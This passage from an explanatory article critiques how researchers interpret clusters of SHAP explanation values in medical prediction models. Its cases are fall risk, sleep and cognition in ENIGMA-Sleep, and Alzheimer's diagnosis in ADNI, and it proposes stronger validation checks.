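$$E[\,Y \mid f(X),\, g(X)\,] = f(X)$$

If the model estimated risk correctly from its inputs, then among patients with a predicted 20% risk of falling, 20% of each group would fall, however the analyst formed the groups. If knowing a patient's group improves the prediction, the model has an error.

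The fall study contains a possible example. Two profiles each had 760 held-out patients and similar average predictions, 17.6% and 17.0%, but 143 patients in the first profile had a fall, compared with only 95 in the second. The model may overestimate the risk of patients like those in the second profile, where prior falls and circulatory treatment were among the main contributions. Nine profiles make 36 pairs, so some gaps will appear by chance, and the hospital would have to check this one on new patients before correcting the model.

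### Choosing groups by eye

Groups are hard to judge when researchers choose them partly by how they look, as a third study shows. *Prediction of cognitive performance by demographics, sleep, and brain morphometry* comes from ENIGMA-Sleep, an international collaboration that pools data on sleep and the brain. The researchers trained models on 845 people from Greifswald, Germany. One model predicted reaction times on the Stroop test, which measures how well people ignore distracting information, and another predicted memory scores.

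The researchers used numerical criteria and visual inspection to look for clear, interpretable groups of people with similar SHAP values. They settled on four groups for the Stroop test and six for memory.

Interpretable groups are useful to readers, but a clustering selected for clear separation is poor evidence that the groups are separate. Even in data without groups, some clusterings would look tidier than others if researchers tried many. A fair check would shuffle the test scores before training, then repeat the entire selection, including the visual inspection. If people who didn't know which data were real found equally clear groups in the shuffled version, the original separation would mean little.

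Adding sleep to the model did not make its predictions more accurate. For the Stroop test, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.43 with only age, sex, body mass index and depression scores, and still 0.43 with sleep added. For memory, it was 0.29 both times. Some of the groups nevertheless differ in how sleep contributes to the predictions. Those differences describe the model correctly, but the model may have learned some of them from noise.

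The researchers then wrote each group as a rule about the original features, such as a range of ages, and looked for the groups in other cohorts by applying the rules. People counted as members of a group only if they met its rule and no other. For the Stroop test, two of the four groups reappeared in Liège and one in San Diego. For memory, three of the six reappeared in Stockholm.

This test is weaker than it sounds. A rule about older men will find members in any cohort that includes older men, and none in a cohort of young women. The result therefore depends on who took part in the study, and doesn't show whether clustering the new SHAP values would have produced the same group. The contributions within the recovered groups were broadly similar to those in Greifswald, but the researchers used the same model and reference data throughout, so people with similar features were bound to get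 similar SHAP values. A more convincing test would cluster each new cohort independently and use the adjusted Rand index to compare the resulting groups with those assigned by the rules.

The ENIGMA-Sleep researchers write that the clusters "should not be interpreted as biological subtypes" and describe them as recurring patterns in the model's decisions. Their evidence supports that description better than it would support a claim about kinds of people.

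### Outcomes that the model never saw

A real kind of patient should differ from other patients in ways that the researchers didn't use to find the group. The best evidence is an outcome that was neither an input to the model nor its target:

- For patients, it could be the response to a drug, the later course of the illness or a tissue sample examined afterwards.
- For borrowers who default, it could be whether they lost a job or had too many loans.
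- For machines, it could be the damaged part that a mechanic finds on opening the engine.

The comparison has to take predicted risk into account. Suppose one group of patients has an average predicted risk of 40% and another has 10%. The first group will probably stay in hospital longer and need more care because its members are more seriously ill. If patients with the same predicted risk still respond differently to a drug depending on their group, severity is a much less likely explanation.

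Neither the migraine study nor the fall study provides evidence of this kind. Yang and colleagues show that their groups differ in age, attack frequency and blood pressure, but these were inputs to the model. Schulte-Althoff and colleagues used new patients but the same outcome, falls, so their result shows that the profiles also apply to other patients in the same hospital.

Their profiles may also depend on how that hospital keeps records. The model used data up to the first fall for patients who fell and up to discharge for everyone else. When the researchers predicted falls from only the first 24 hours of a stay, the AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.80. Nursing assessments were missing for 76% of patients, and just knowing whether an assessment existed improved the predictions. A large contribution from one type of record may therefore reflect what staff wrote down as well as the patient's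 condition. Repeating the study in another hospital would help separate the two.

### From the model's reasons to treatment

An ambitious use of SHAP clusters is to choose treatments. Lin and Fukuyama (2026) compare clusters 1 and 6, both made up of people with Alzheimer's disease. The clusters differed most in the SHAP values of the interview-based dementia rating and the short test of mental function. The rating contributed more to the Alzheimer's score in cluster 6, and the test contributed more in cluster 1. Lin and Fukuyama suggest that treatments might work better if they targeted the abilities covered by the rating in cluster 6 and those covered by the test in cluster 1.

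The difference between the clusters is less clear than it seems. Since only differences between class scores affect the probabilities, it helps to compare the contributions towards Alzheimer's with those towards mild impairment, the closest alternative:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, contribution to Alzheimer's | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Rating, contribution to mild impairment | −0.19 | 0.59 |
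| Rating, difference | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Test, contribution to Alzheimer's | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Test, contribution to mild impairment | −0.87 | −0.02 |
| Test, difference | 1.71 | 0.33 |

The rating matters more in cluster 1 than in cluster 6 for the model's choice of Alzheimer's over mild impairment, contrary to the assumption behind the suggestion. It matters more in cluster 6 only for the choice of Alzheimer's over normal cognition.

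Both scores also help to define the diagnosis that the model predicts. The data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running American study. *Conversion to Mild Cognitive Impairment and Alzheimer’s Disease Dementia Related to Apathy* lists its criteria for people joining the study:

| Group | Short test | Dementia rating |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition | 24–30 | 0 |
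| Mild impairment | 24–30 | 0.5 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 20–26 | 0.5 or 1 |

*Sex differences in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the study diagnoses its participants using nearly the same limits. The model uses a more detailed version of the rating, which adds up scores for six areas of life but comes from the same interview. The two scores don't settle the diagnosis alone, because doctors also use a memory test and other clinical criteria. Still, a rating above 0 rules out normal cognition, so it's no surprise that the model learned to rely on it.

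Xu and Costen (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Multiclass Classification of Cognitive Stages Using Plasma Biomarkers, Clinical Assessments*, measured how much this circularity matters in 655 ADNI participants. Models that used only the rating, the short test and a questionnaire about daily activities reached an AUC of 0.954. Models that instead used blood markers, a risk gene and demographic data reached 0.746 at best. In a model with all of these features, the rating alone accounted for 41.7% of the total absolute SHAP value. Xu and Costen conclude that the higher AUC is inflated, although some of the gap may exist because cognitive tests measure dementia better than blood tests do. *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status* criticizes the same practice in another data set, where researchers used the dementia rating to predict a diagnosis derived from it.

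So the two clusters may partly reflect which diagnostic criteria each person met most clearly. The clusters describe the model correctly, but they reveal less about the disease than a difference in blood markers or brain tissue would.

Even without this circularity, a feature that predicts a disease need not be one whose change would treat it. The test score is low because the disease has damaged the brain. A patient who practiced the test questions might score higher, and the model would then give a lower probability of Alzheimer's, but the disease would be unchanged. The other two medical studies contain similar cases:

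- Orders for physical therapy raised the predicted risk of falling. Hospitals order it for people who already have trouble moving, so canceling it would not make them safer.
- Age raised the predictions in both studies, and no treatment can lower it.
- Women without nausea had a higher predicted volume of hyperintensities. Yang and colleagues warn against concluding that nausea protects the brain.

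Acting on the model's reasons is safer when the goal is to change the model's own decision. For example, paying down applicant A's debts would lower the score below the lender's cut-off. The lender's model makes that decision, so its reasons are the real causes of the refusal. But they don't show whether paying down the debts would make A more likely to repay the loan, because that depends on the world outside the model.

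Lin and Fukuyama present their idea as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one. People with the same diagnosis can have different difficulties. The rating covers memory and problem-solving in everyday life, while the test covers orientation, attention, recall and language. A therapy can help someone cope with a particular difficulty without slowing the disease. If the clusters separate people with different difficulties, they could help doctors choose such a therapy.

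For that purpose, though, the raw results are probably a better guide. The individual scores show which of the six areas is impaired, whereas a large SHAP value for the total rating doesn't. Lin and Fukuyama also say in their discussion that solutions built for each group are more effective than a general one, but this is still a hypothesis because they tested no treatments.

A randomized trial could test the idea by assigning people in both clusters at random to one of the two therapies. If the hypothesis is right, each therapy will work better in its own cluster, so an overall benefit from either one wouldn't be enough to support it. Detecting a difference between the clusters in how well the therapies work would take about four times as many patients as detecting an overall difference of the same size. The trial should also compare choosing therapy by SHAP cluster with choosing it from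 the raw scores, since the clusters are worth using only if they lead to better choices.
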